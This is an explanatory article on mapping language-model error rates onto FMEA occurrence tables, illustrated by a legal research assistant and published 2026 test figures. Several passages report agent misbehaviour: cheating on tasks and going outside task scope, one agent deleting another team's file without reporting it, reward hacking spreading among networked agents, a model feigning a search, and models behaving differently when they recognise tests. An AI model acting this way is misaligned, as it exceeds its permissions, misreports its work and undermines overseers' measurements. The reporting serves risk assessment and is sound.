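# Converting per-query language-model error probabilities into FMEA occurrence ratings

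## What does an FMEA occurrence rating measure?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a system can fail and deciding which to work on first. A team fills in a worksheet, usually with one row per cause of failure, and scores each row. The US military wrote down an early version in 1949, NASA's contractors were using variants by the early 1960s, and car makers adopted the method in the 1970s. The best-known scoring tables come from the car industry, especially the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade body that publishes reference manuals for suppliers.

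One of the scores, the occurrence rating (O), records how often the team expects a failure. What it measures depends on which table the team uses. Older tables tie each rating to a failure rate, so O is a coarse label for a probability. The main design table in the industry's 2019 handbook has no rates and bases O on how familiar the design is and how well the team has guarded against the cause. The team can therefore convert a language model's measured error probability directly into a rating with the older tables, but not with that one.

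### One worksheet row

The following example uses a legal research assistant, built on a language model, that answers lawyers' questions and cites court decisions in support. The entries and numbers are invented.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer cites a court decision that does not exist | The search step found no relevant document and the model produced a citation anyway | A lawyer relies on a false authority | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |

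A failure mode is a specific way a system can fail. The failure mode in this row is hallucination, which is output that states something false or unsupported as if it were true. The severity rating (S) scores how bad the effect is. iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, a help page for FMEA software, lists 8 as the loss of a product's primary function, which seems about right for a research tool that invents its sources. The detection rating (D) scores how likely the failure is to escape the controls, with 10 the worst. *Failure Effects and Resolution of Modes* (Selvan, Jegadheesan and colleagues, 2013), a study of mould designs in a foundry, includes a table that attaches percentages to D. In that table, a 6 means that 46 to 55% of defects reach the customer, so the 6 in this row describes a citation checker that misses about half of the invented sources.

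The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three ratings, S × O × D, here 8 × 4 × 6 = 192. Teams use it to rank rows, and they rescore a row after acting on it. The sample row in *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a Quality-One reference card revised in April 2002, concerns a badly run FMEA and starts at S 10, O 5 and D 2, for an RPN of 100. Bringing in a trained facilitator lowers O to 2 and the RPN to 40, while S stays at 10.

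The 4 in the O column came from the per-query probability (p), which is the chance that one request to the model produces the failure in question. Suppose testing put p for invented citations at 1 in 2,000, or 0.0005. That rate corresponds to a 4 in the older of the two tables below.

O is an ordinal rating, so its values give an order but no distances or ratios, unlike p. At a p of 0.002, 1,000 requests will on average produce twice as many failures as at a p of 0.001. An O of 8 means only "more often than a 4". In the older table, an 8 stands for 1 in 8 and a 4 for 1 in 2,000, a factor of 250. Going from 1 to 2 also doubles the rating, but the rate rises tenfold. Selvan and colleagues count multiplying such ratings among the faults of the RPN.

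### Two tables with rates in them

Selvan and colleagues print the older table and call it traditional. iGrafx also prints it, under a heading that attributes it to AIAG. The last two columns are calculated from the printed rates. The ratio is each row's rate divided by the rate in the row below.

| O | Description | Failure rate | Per million | Ratio to next row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
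| 10 | Very high: almost inevitable | 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 1.5 |
| 9 | Very high | 1 in 3 | 333,000 | 2.7 |
| 8 | High: repeated failures | 1 in 8 | 125,000 | 2.5 |
| 7 | High | 1 in 20 | 50,000 | 4 |
| 6 | Moderate: occasional failures | 1 in 80 | 12,500 | 5 |
| 5 | Moderate | 1 in 400 | 2,500 | 5 |
| 4 | Moderate | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Low: relatively few failures | 1 in 15,000 | 67 | 10 |
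| 2 | Low | 1 in 150,000 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 1 | Remote: failure is unlikely | 1 in 1,500,000 | 0.67 | |

The Quality-One card includes a later table for design FMEA, the variant that studies a product's design. The table gives rates as failures per thousand vehicles or items.

| O | Description | Per thousand | As 1 in N | Ratio to next row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Very high: persistent failures | 100 or more | 10 | 2 |
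| 9 | Very high | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 8 | High: frequent failures | 20 | 50 | 2 |
| 7 | High | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| 6 | Moderate: occasional failures | 5 | 200 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Moderate | 2 | 500 | 2 |
| 4 | Moderate | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 3 | Low: relatively few failures | 0.5 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 2 | Low | 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 | Remote: failure is unlikely | 0.01 or fewer | 100,000 | |

On a logarithmic scale, every step would multiply the rate by the same factor. Neither table does that, though both are closer to logarithmic than to linear. From top to bottom, the older table covers a factor of 750,000, or 5.9 orders of magnitude, in nine steps. Equal factors would each be 750,000^(1/9), about 4.5, but the actual factors run from 1.5 to 10 and are largest where failures are rare. The per-thousand table covers a factor of 10,000, so equal factors would be about 2.8. Its first seven factors from the top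 are between 2 and 2.5, and the last two are 5 and 10.

These tables cover failure rates well above the parts-per-million defect rates they are often said to be made for. Seven of the ten rows in the older table stand for 500 failures per million or more, and its top row stands for one failure in two. The per-thousand table goes down only to 10 per million. The common description has some basis, since some manufacturers do work at parts-per-million rates. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), a training course on the 2019 handbook, puts many car makers below 20 defects per million, against an industry average of 0.23%, or 2,300 per million. But a company's quality target is not the same as the range of its rating scale. A language model that fails once in 20 requests rates 7 in the older table and 9 in the per-thousand one.

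The per-thousand table is the weaker of the two for rare failures. It assigns a rating of 1 to every failure rate at or below 1 in 100,000, so failures at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million get the same rating.

Both tables list single rates rather than ranges, so teams need a rule for values that fall between rows. In Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain*, Carl Carlson, who has written a book on FMEA, advises taking the higher rating. On the older table, 1 in 1,000 falls between the rows for 5 and 4, so it gets a 5.

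### What the rates are rates of

Both tables use a countable item as the unit. The per-thousand table has "vehicles/items" in every row, and its heading specifies failure rates over the design life. Accendo Reliability likewise says that O covers the product's design life for a design and production for a manufacturing process. Carlson's design example is a power steering pump with an expected failure rate of 1 in 2,000 from a wrongly specified fluid. Each pump counts once, no matter how often the driver steers. A per-query probability is measured per use, so the same number can describe a very different amount of failure. A team therefore has to state its exposure unit, meaning what it counts the probability over, before it uses the table.

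Some tables also assume a stable process. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a scale for manufacturing processes, lists parts per million, a failure rate and a capability index called Ppk side by side. Ppk is the distance from the average measurement to the nearest tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. Its rating 1 pairs 1 in 1,000,000 with a Ppk of 1.67, which puts the nearest limit five standard deviations from the average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about 0.3 parts per million fall beyond that limit, or 0.6 beyond both limits if they are equally close. This conversion from Ppk to a failure rate fails if the average drifts or the distribution has a fatter tail than the normal.

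The citation example has no equivalent of Ppk, because a court decision either exists or does not. There is no measurement, such as a diameter, whose drift towards a tolerance limit would give early warning. So p has to be estimated by counting failures in a sample of requests. iGrafx also sets O this way, converting 1 error in 20 samples into a rating of 7. The estimate applies to the model version, instructions and mix of requests in the sample. Changing any of these can change p while the rating in the worksheet stays the same.

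Carlson reports that practitioners have argued over whether O should rate the failure mode, the effect or the cause, and that most standards, including AIAG's, apply it to the cause. Rating each cause separately lets a team see which to fix first. For example, a cable can break because someone chose a material that corrodes or because the cable is too thin and cracks from fatigue. Omnex's *Understanding Core Tools* (2019), a course on the previous AIAG manual, defines O as the likelihood that a specific cause will occur and result in the failure mode within the design life.

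Under this definition, O stands for P(C and F), the probability that the cause C and the failure mode F occur together. It is easy to misread as P(F given C), the probability of failure once the cause is present. One of Carlson's readers read it that way and asked why published examples give a cause such as wrongly specified material a 2 or a 4, when a part made of the wrong material would always fail and so deserve a 10. Carlson answered that the team rates the chance of the cause and the failure occurring together.

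Most tests of language models count failures of a given kind regardless of cause, which gives P(F) rather than either of those quantities. The 1 in 2,000 in the worksheet row was such a figure, but it was entered as if a single cause produced every failure. Suppose that four-fifths of the invented citations follow an empty search and one-fifth follow a question about a case that never existed. The rates by cause are then 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 10,000. With Carlson's rule for values between rows, the per-thousand table gives them a 3 and a 2. The older table gives both a 4, the same as the undivided total, so the extra diagnostic work of splitting failures by cause would not change the rating on that table in this example.

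Controls that prevent a failure count towards O, and controls that catch it afterwards count towards D. For the research assistant, an instruction to answer "no authority found" after an empty search is a prevention control, and the citation checker is a detection control. The team should therefore measure the p used for O on the assistant's output with the instruction in place, before the checker removes anything. If the team measures p after the checker and also counts the checker under D, it counts the same protection twice.

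Another of Carlson's readers argued that O for software should always be 10, because a bug on a given path through a program fires every time the program takes that path. Carlson disagreed, having seen both high and low ratings for software. The argument is even weaker for a language model, which usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a real citation one time and an invented one the next. Even without that randomness, it would be uncertain which questions users will send. p is an average over both the random word choices and the questions users send.

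### The 2008 and 2019 revisions

AIAG issued its FMEA manual in 1993, 1995, 2001 and 2008. The fourth edition, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008), changed the severity, occurrence and detection tables to make them "more meaningful to real world analysis and usage", according to its foreword. Omnex's reproduction of the occurrence table for design FMEAs includes criteria in words. A 10 means new technology or a new design with no history, a 5 means occasional failures in similar designs or in simulation and testing, and a 1 means that a preventive control has eliminated the failure.

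The 2008 scales still list failure rates but assign them different ratings. In Carlson's examples, which use those scales, the steering pump's failure rate of 1 in 2,000 gets a 5 on the design scale. A hardening machine with wrong electrical settings, at 1 in 100,000, gets a 3 on the process scale. The per-thousand table gives the same two rates a 3 and a 1. The higher ratings on the 2008 scales leave the lower ones for rarer failures.

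It also means that O is ambiguous without its table. A failure at 1 in 2,000 gets a 4 on the oldest table, a 3 on the per-thousand table and a 5 on the 2008 design scale. In the worksheet row, the RPN would be 192, 144 or 240 for the same model with the same error rate. Old tables also stay in use, and Selvan and colleagues still printed the oldest one in 2013, five years after the fourth edition.

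The larger change came in June 2019, when AIAG (2019) and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) merged their manuals into a single handbook. Omnex reproduces the handbook's main design table, in which a 10 is for the first use of a new technology anywhere, with no operating experience. A 5 is for detail changes to an earlier design that uses proven technology, and a 2 is for an almost identical, mature design with long exposure in the field. None of the ten rows gives a rate. Omnex says O in this scheme measures how effective the prevention controls are and "may not reflect the actual likelihood of occurrence", and it warns against comparing one team's ratings with another's.

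The AIAG & VDA handbook kept rates in an appendix. Gray, an AIAG director, lists two alternative occurrence tables in the slide presentation *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2019), one in incidents per thousand items or vehicles and one based on time. A year later AIAG and VDA withdrew the time-based design table, according to the corrections in Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020). They kept the incidents-per-thousand table and reworded only a footnote. The engineering society SAE International also revised its occurrence criteria in *J1739* (2021), which includes material from the handbook.

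The argument for dropping failure rates is that teams often didn't have them. Levinson (2020), in *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance*, welcomes the change because an engineer using the old tables without a capability study might have to guess. *A Tool for Ensuring Consistent Occurrence Ranking in FMEAs* (2008) describes the same problem with new parts that have no field data. Rating by "feel" gave inconsistent results within and across projects, so the paper uses a multiple-choice questionnaire to calculate the rating. Carlson goes further, treating the printed rates only as a guideline and O as a subjective judgement that also draws on past products and on how much the design has changed.

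That reasoning fits a steering pump, which nobody can run through a thousand service lives before launch, much better than it fits a language model. A team can send the research assistant thousands of questions in the week before release and count the invented citations. For all but the rarest failures, that count is better evidence of how often the failure occurs than the novelty of the design is. The main 2019 table doesn't use such a count, so a first-of-its-kind assistant with no operating record starts at or near 10 whether it invents a citation once in 20 answers or once in 20,000. The handbook's note that occurrence "can drop based on product validation activities" lets a team lower the rating after testing, but it doesn't attach an error rate to any row. The per-thousand alternative in the appendix is the better choice for a team that has measured p.

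## Where do measured language-model error rates fall on the existing tables?

The language-model error rates that developers and testers published in 2026 range from 63% down to less than 1 in 100,000. They correspond to occurrence ratings from 10 to 3 on the older table and from 10 to 1 on the per-thousand table. Most of the high rates come from tests built to provoke failures, while most of the low ones come from samples of ordinary traffic. The rating therefore depends on the requests used to measure the error rate as well as on the model.

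All the ratings below follow Carlson's rule for rates between rows, so O is the lowest rating whose printed rate is at least p. A rate of 0.8%, or 8 per thousand, falls between the per-thousand table's rows for 6 (5 per thousand) and 7 (10 per thousand), so it gets a 7. On the older table it falls between 1 in 400 and 1 in 80, so it gets a 6. The rule is conservative and can overstate a rate by as much as the gap between two rows, which is a factor of ten at the bottom of either table.

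### Tests built to find failures

The widest spread is in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests on new models. One test measures how often AI agents (models that carry out a task step by step with software tools) cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Each figure is the mean over the 25 scenarios, which gives them equal weight regardless of how common each situation is in real work.

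The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in its tests of models' hacking skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that read the runs may have missed some cases.

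Errors on easy questions are less common. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 2% to 4% of answers wrong on a single try. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants, and the same five models failed on an average of 14.2% of families when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The error rate on easy questions in general is presumably lower, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

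Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to get models past their safeguards. It counts 157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. This is a rate per message, like a per-query probability, but the people sending the messages were trying to cause the failure.

### Samples of ordinary traffic

OpenAI has measured much lower rates in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final response in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Per 100,000 responses, it flagged 322.3 for fabricated facts, 110.2 for disallowed sexual content, 11.4 for helping with non-violent crime, 4.6 for supporting extremism and 3.7 for giving unsafe help with self-harm.

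The sample of OpenAI's traffic excludes company accounts, software that calls the model directly, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The figure for fabricated facts counts only responses that present something as true when the model's written reasoning indicates that it is not. It excludes other false statements, so the full hallucination rate is probably higher.

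The lowest rate used here is for an earlier model, GPT-5.2, which produced extremist content in 0.8 of every 100,000 responses, or about 1 in 125,000, in December 2025 and January 2026. With one graded response per conversation, that is only about two cases in a sample of roughly 200,000, so the rate is rough.

### Eight rates on both tables

| Failure | Model | Counted per | Rate | About 1 in | O, older table | O, per-thousand table |
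| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating on a task (Gray Swan) | Gemini 3.8 Flash | run | 62.8% | 1.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Easy questions not answered consistently (Kelly and colleagues) | Average of best five | family of prompts | 14.2% | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong answer to an easy question (Kelly and colleagues) | Best five | answer | 2–4% | 25–50 | 7 | 8–9 |
| Cheating on a task (Gray Swan) | GPT-6.2 Astra | run | 0.8% | 125 | 6 | 7 |
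| Fabricated facts (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | response | 0.32% | 310 | 6 | 6 |
| Disallowed sexual content (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | response | 0.11% | 910 | 5 | 5 |
| Help with non-violent crime (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | response | 0.0114% | 8,800 | 4 | 3 |
| Extremist content (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | response | 0.0008% | 125,000 | 3 | 1 |

The highest measured error rate is almost 80,000 times the lowest. Compared with the older table, the per-thousand table gives common failures the same rating or a higher one, and rare failures a lower one. The measured rates extend past both ends of the per-thousand table's scale.

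The per-thousand table gives a 10 to every rate from 10% to 100%, and the rounding rule extends that 10 to any rate above 5%. In Gray Swan's cheating test, Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The older table rates them 8, 9 and 10, but the per-thousand table gives all three a 10. A team using the per-thousand table could therefore replace Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Neon, cut cheating by a factor of nearly eight, and see no change in the occurrence rating. All five models AISI tested also get a 10.

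At the low end, GPT-5.2's rate for extremist content already gets a 1 on the per-thousand table, so a hundredfold improvement would not change its rating. On the older table, the same improvement would lower its rating from 3 to 1.

None of the eight measured rates gets a 1 or a 2 on the older table, because those ratings cover only rates of 1 in 150,000 or lower. Failures that rare may still occur and matter. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. At the high end, the older table separates more of the measured rates than the per-thousand table does. At the low end, it gives a 3 to both GPT-5.2's 0.8 and GPT-5.4's 4.6 extremist responses per 100,000, while the per-thousand table gives them a 1 and a 2.

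### From selected prompts to all traffic

A model can fail often on certain requests and still have a low rate overall, if those requests are rare. Let q be the share of traffic that belongs to some difficult class, f the failure rate within that class and g the failure rate on everything else. Then

p = q × f + (1 − q) × g

If other requests almost never cause the failure, the second term is close to zero, and p is roughly the share of difficult requests times the failure rate on them.

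In the legal research example, suppose that 1% of questions lead to an empty search and that the assistant invents a citation for 4% of those. That is 0.0004 of all questions, or 1 in 2,500. Invented citations after other questions add 1 in 10,000, which brings the total to the 1 in 2,000 in the worksheet. A team that tested only questions with empty searches would measure 4% and might enter a 7 from the older table, instead of the 4 that matches the rate over all questions.

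OpenAI's figures can be used to check this method. For nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues give each model's failure rate in traffic and its failure rate on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. They do not give q, but it can be calculated from a model's two rates. GPT-5.2 failed on 19.0% of the selected harassment prompts and in 56.0 of every 100,000 responses in traffic. Dividing 0.00056 by 0.19 gives a q of 0.29%, or about 1 request in 340. This q is an effective share, meaning the proportion of traffic that would have to be as difficult as the selected prompts to produce the measured rate.

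GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the same kind of prompts. If q stayed the same, its failure rate in traffic should be 0.21 × 0.0029, or about 62 per 100,000 responses. The measured rate was 63.4. The table below repeats the calculation for four other categories, with traffic rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, selected prompts | GPT-5.2, traffic | Implied q | GPT-5.4, selected prompts | GPT-5.4, predicted traffic | GPT-5.4, measured traffic |
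| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 19.0% | 56.0 | 0.29% | 21.0% | 62 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 5.7% | 48 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 88.7 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 152 | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% | 5.0 | 0.11% | 1.3% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% | 13.2 | 0.17% | 0.0% | 0 | 11.4 |

In seven of the nine categories, both models failed on some of the selected prompts. The predictions for those seven are off by at most a factor of 2.7, and each gets the same rating as the measured rate on both tables. Matching the rating is fairly easy, however, because the ratings are coarse. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same traffic rates as GPT-5.2 gives the right rating in all nine categories on the older table and in six on the per-thousand table.

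The method fails for non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the selected prompts was 0.0%, so the product is zero and O would be 1 on both tables, but the measured rate gets a 4 and a 3. Either the failures came from requests unlike the selected ones, which are covered by the term with g that the simple product omits, or the model fails on prompts like the selected ones too rarely for the test to detect. For extremist content, both models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the selected prompts, so q cannot be calculated, even though the rate in traffic rose from 0.8 to 4.6.

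Williams and colleagues avoid the problem by taking a random sample of conversations with the previous model instead of selecting difficult prompts. They have the new model write the next response and count the failures. For non-violent wrongdoing, this method predicted a rate of 12.0 per 100,000, close to the measured 11.4. Most of their predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. That 21-fold error moves the rating by only one point on either table.

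A team needs its own traffic to do this well. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, still small compared with most gaps between rows on the older table. But a team can learn little from general chat about how often lawyers ask questions that lead to an empty search. For a new legal assistant, it would need a pilot with real users, or at least a log of the questions lawyers put to an existing search tool.

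Developers sometimes publish only a relative improvement, which cannot give a rating because O depends on the rate that remains. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update reduced undesirable responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%, which is a reduction by a factor of 2.9 to 5.

### The objection that a benchmark frequency is not a probability

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. They object to calling that proportion a probability of unsafe behaviour because it is usually reported without any statement of uncertainty and measures resistance to a particular set of prompts, which may have little in common with what users send. They prefer the term "observed frequency".

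The objection matters for occurrence ratings. GPT-5.4's 21.0% error rate on selected harassment prompts would get a 9 on the older table and a 10 on the per-thousand table, while its rate in traffic gets a 5 and a 4, respectively. A team that copied the benchmark result into the worksheet would be rating the difficulty of the test rather than how often the error occurs in use.

Yu and colleagues propose a correction that uses the same product as above, multiplying one minus the refusal rate by how common such requests are in real use. They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and request frequencies from WildChat. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts, and 5 in 10,000 real requests concerned self-harm, so the result is 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 90,000.

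Two of the paper's four printed results do not follow from its formula. For violence and extremism, 0.194 × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, but the paper prints 0.0115. For sexual content, 0.152 × 0.0593 is about 0.009, but it prints 0.0012. The first mistake would raise the rating on the per-thousand table from 5 to 8.

The formula is also accurate only if the benchmark prompts are typical of real requests in their category. If the benchmark contains explicit requests for harmful instructions but the traffic count includes anyone who mentions the subject, the product will be too high. The formula counts every response that is not a refusal as harmful, although a model can answer a question about self-harm safely.

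Tests can also understate a rate. Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, the measured rate will be too low, and multiplying by the share of difficult requests will not correct that.

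A benchmark frequency belongs in the O column only if the test prompts are a fair sample of the traffic that the row describes, or if the team has converted it with a measured q and some check on the remaining traffic. Either way, the worksheet should give the rate and its source next to the rating, for example "63.4 per 100,000 ChatGPT responses, March 2026". Without a conversion, the benchmark can still be used to compare two models on the same prompts.

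Even a rate measured in a realistic setting may not hold in a different one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a separate experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On the older table, 2% gets a 7, while 44% and 94% both get a 10. A team that measured its agents one at a time and then deployed them in a group with a shared record would have the wrong rating, even if the models and tasks stayed the same.

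The rate also depends on which outputs the team counts. Kucharski, in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, imagines a model that checks each day's news for an event that happens on 1 day in 1,000, and that gets the answer wrong 1% of the time. Counted over all days, the 1% error rate gets a 6 on the older table. But the model reports an event that did not happen on 0.999% of days and correctly reports a real one on only 0.099%, so about 91% of its alerts are false. If the worksheet's failure mode is "the alert is false" and the team counts over alerts, O is 10.

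## What counts as one opportunity to fail?

In the occurrence tables, each manufactured item, such as the steering pump, counts as one opportunity to fail over its design life. A language model has no natural equivalent, so a team could count its failures per sentence, per response, per conversation, per user in a year or over the whole deployment. That choice alone can move the rating from near the bottom of the scale to the top.

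*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses a distinction from older software engineering. A system that responds to separate requests has a failure probability per request, while a system that runs continuously has a failure rate per hour, and the two are not interchangeable. Language models can fit either description. The unit can also be larger than one response. Zhao gives the example of a billing dispute, which a customer and a support model may need several turns to resolve.

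### From one query to a year of queries

If one query fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. Suppose that queries are independent, so that knowing the outcome of one does not help to predict another. The chance that n queries all succeed is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance P of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the legal research example, 1 in every 10,000 queries is about a case that never existed and leads to an invented citation. A lawyer who sends 20 queries a day for 250 working days sends 5,000 a year. The chance of at least one such citation in that year is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or 39%.

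| Exposure unit | Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | O, older table | O, per-thousand table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One query | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 4 | 2 |
| One long conversation | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 5 | 4 |
| One lawyer for a week | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 6 | 7 |
| One lawyer for a year | 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 10 | 10 |
| A firm of 50 lawyers for a year | 250,000 | 25 | almost 100% | 10 | 10 |

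The lawyer's chance passes 5%, where the per-thousand table's 10 begins, after 513 queries, on the 26th working day.

A lawyer-year is probably the closest match to a pump's design life. If the original worksheet row uses a lawyer-year and counts all invented citations, at a rate of 1 in 2,000, P is 92%. This raises O from 4 to 10 and the RPN from 192 to 480.

The expected number of failures, n × p, is close to P, the probability of at least one failure, when n × p is below about 0.1. At higher values, n × p exceeds P by a growing margin. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) treats the two as equal for a model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1 a day, but the probability of at least one on a given day is 63%, so more than a third of days would have none.

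P is nearly useless for ranking failures when it covers a whole deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information over billions of requests. Over a billion requests, a failure with a rate of 1 in 100 million and one with a rate of 1 in 100 are both practically certain to happen, so both get an occurrence rating of 10. Their expected counts still differ, at 10 and 10 million failures.

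The expected count of failures, unlike P, doesn't require independent queries. It requires only the correct average p, because expected values add whether or not the failures are linked. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses the expected count to compare models but states that it assumes independence.

### Sentences and clinical notes

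Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and as a major hallucination if it could also change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

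The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences (1.47%), and 84 of them (44%) were major. But a doctor signs a whole note, not a sentence. The 450 notes averaged 28.9 sentences and 0.42 hallucinations each (191/450). If hallucinations were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one, since 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^28.9 ≈ 0.35.

| Hallucinations counted | Per | Rate | O, older table | O, per-thousand table |
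| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | sentence | 1.47% | 7 | 8 |
| All | note, if independent | 35% | 10 | 10 |
| Major | sentence | 0.65% | 6 | 7 |
| Major | note, if independent | 17% | 9 | 10 |

The study also counted omissions, but per transcript sentence instead of per note sentence. Doctors found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences contained relevant information missing from the notes, a rate of 3.45%. Asgari and colleagues compare this with the 1.47% hallucination rate and conclude that omissions are more common. That is true, but the comparison understates the gap because the transcripts have almost four times as many sentences as the notes. There were 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations per note, a ratio of 9 instead of 2.3. Both percentages get an occurrence rating of 7 on the older table.

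The 35% is also rough, because the experiments differed so much. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, and it produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while another experiment produced 3. Treating the run with 54 separately from the other 17 lowers the estimate to about 31%, which is enough to lower O on the older table from 10 to 9. The 450 notes also include a run written by clinicians, who hallucinated slightly more than the model did, so the pooled rate is not purely the model's.

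Counting notes directly is better. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians used an AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. They reported hallucinations in 41 of the 356 drafts they assessed, or 11.5%. That rate gets an 8 on the older table and doesn't depend on assuming independence. It may be lower than 35% because the scribe was better, but the checks were also lighter. Each physician reviewed drafts of their own visits and filled in a survey that took a median of 38 seconds, whereas the doctors in the GPT-4 study went through the transcript sentence by sentence.

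The survey by Taylor and colleagues, which covered hallucinations, omissions, wrongly included information and bias, also allows a small test of whether these four kinds of error occur independently. If they did, 65% of the notes would have had none of them. The actual share was 68%, so different kinds of error occurred in the same note slightly more often than chance would predict.

Asgari and colleagues then graded likelihood and severity, much as an FMEA team would. Their likelihood scale has five categories, from very low to very high, with cut-offs at 1%, 10%, 60% and 90%. They express the cut-offs as counts per 25 examples, the size of one experiment. The pooled average of 10.6 hallucinations per 25 notes is 42%, which rates as "medium", while the rate per sentence is "low". Major hallucinations rate as "medium" per note and "very low" per sentence.

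The conversion has two flaws. The scale equates 0.5 in 25 with 1%, but 0.5 in 25 is 2%. The conversion would also give the experiment with 54 hallucinations in 25 notes a rate of 216%, which is too high to be a probability and can only be an average count.

The severity scale has five grades, from minor to catastrophic, based on both the injury and the number of patients affected. The death of one patient is major, and the deaths of several are catastrophic. A risk chart then combines likelihood with severity. A fault that repeats in many patients' notes could raise both grades, so exposure can count twice.

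### Failures that come in clusters

An average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every user faces that chance on every query, or that one user in 1,000 gets the failure every time and nobody else does. Suppose 10,000 users send 1,000 queries each. Both cases produce about 10,000 failures. In the first, they are spread over about 6,300 users, so a randomly chosen user has a 63% chance of at least one. In the second, ten users get 1,000 failures each, so the chance is 0.1%. Based on these per-user chances, the first case rates a 10 in both tables, and the second rates a 5 in the older table and a 4 in the per-thousand table.

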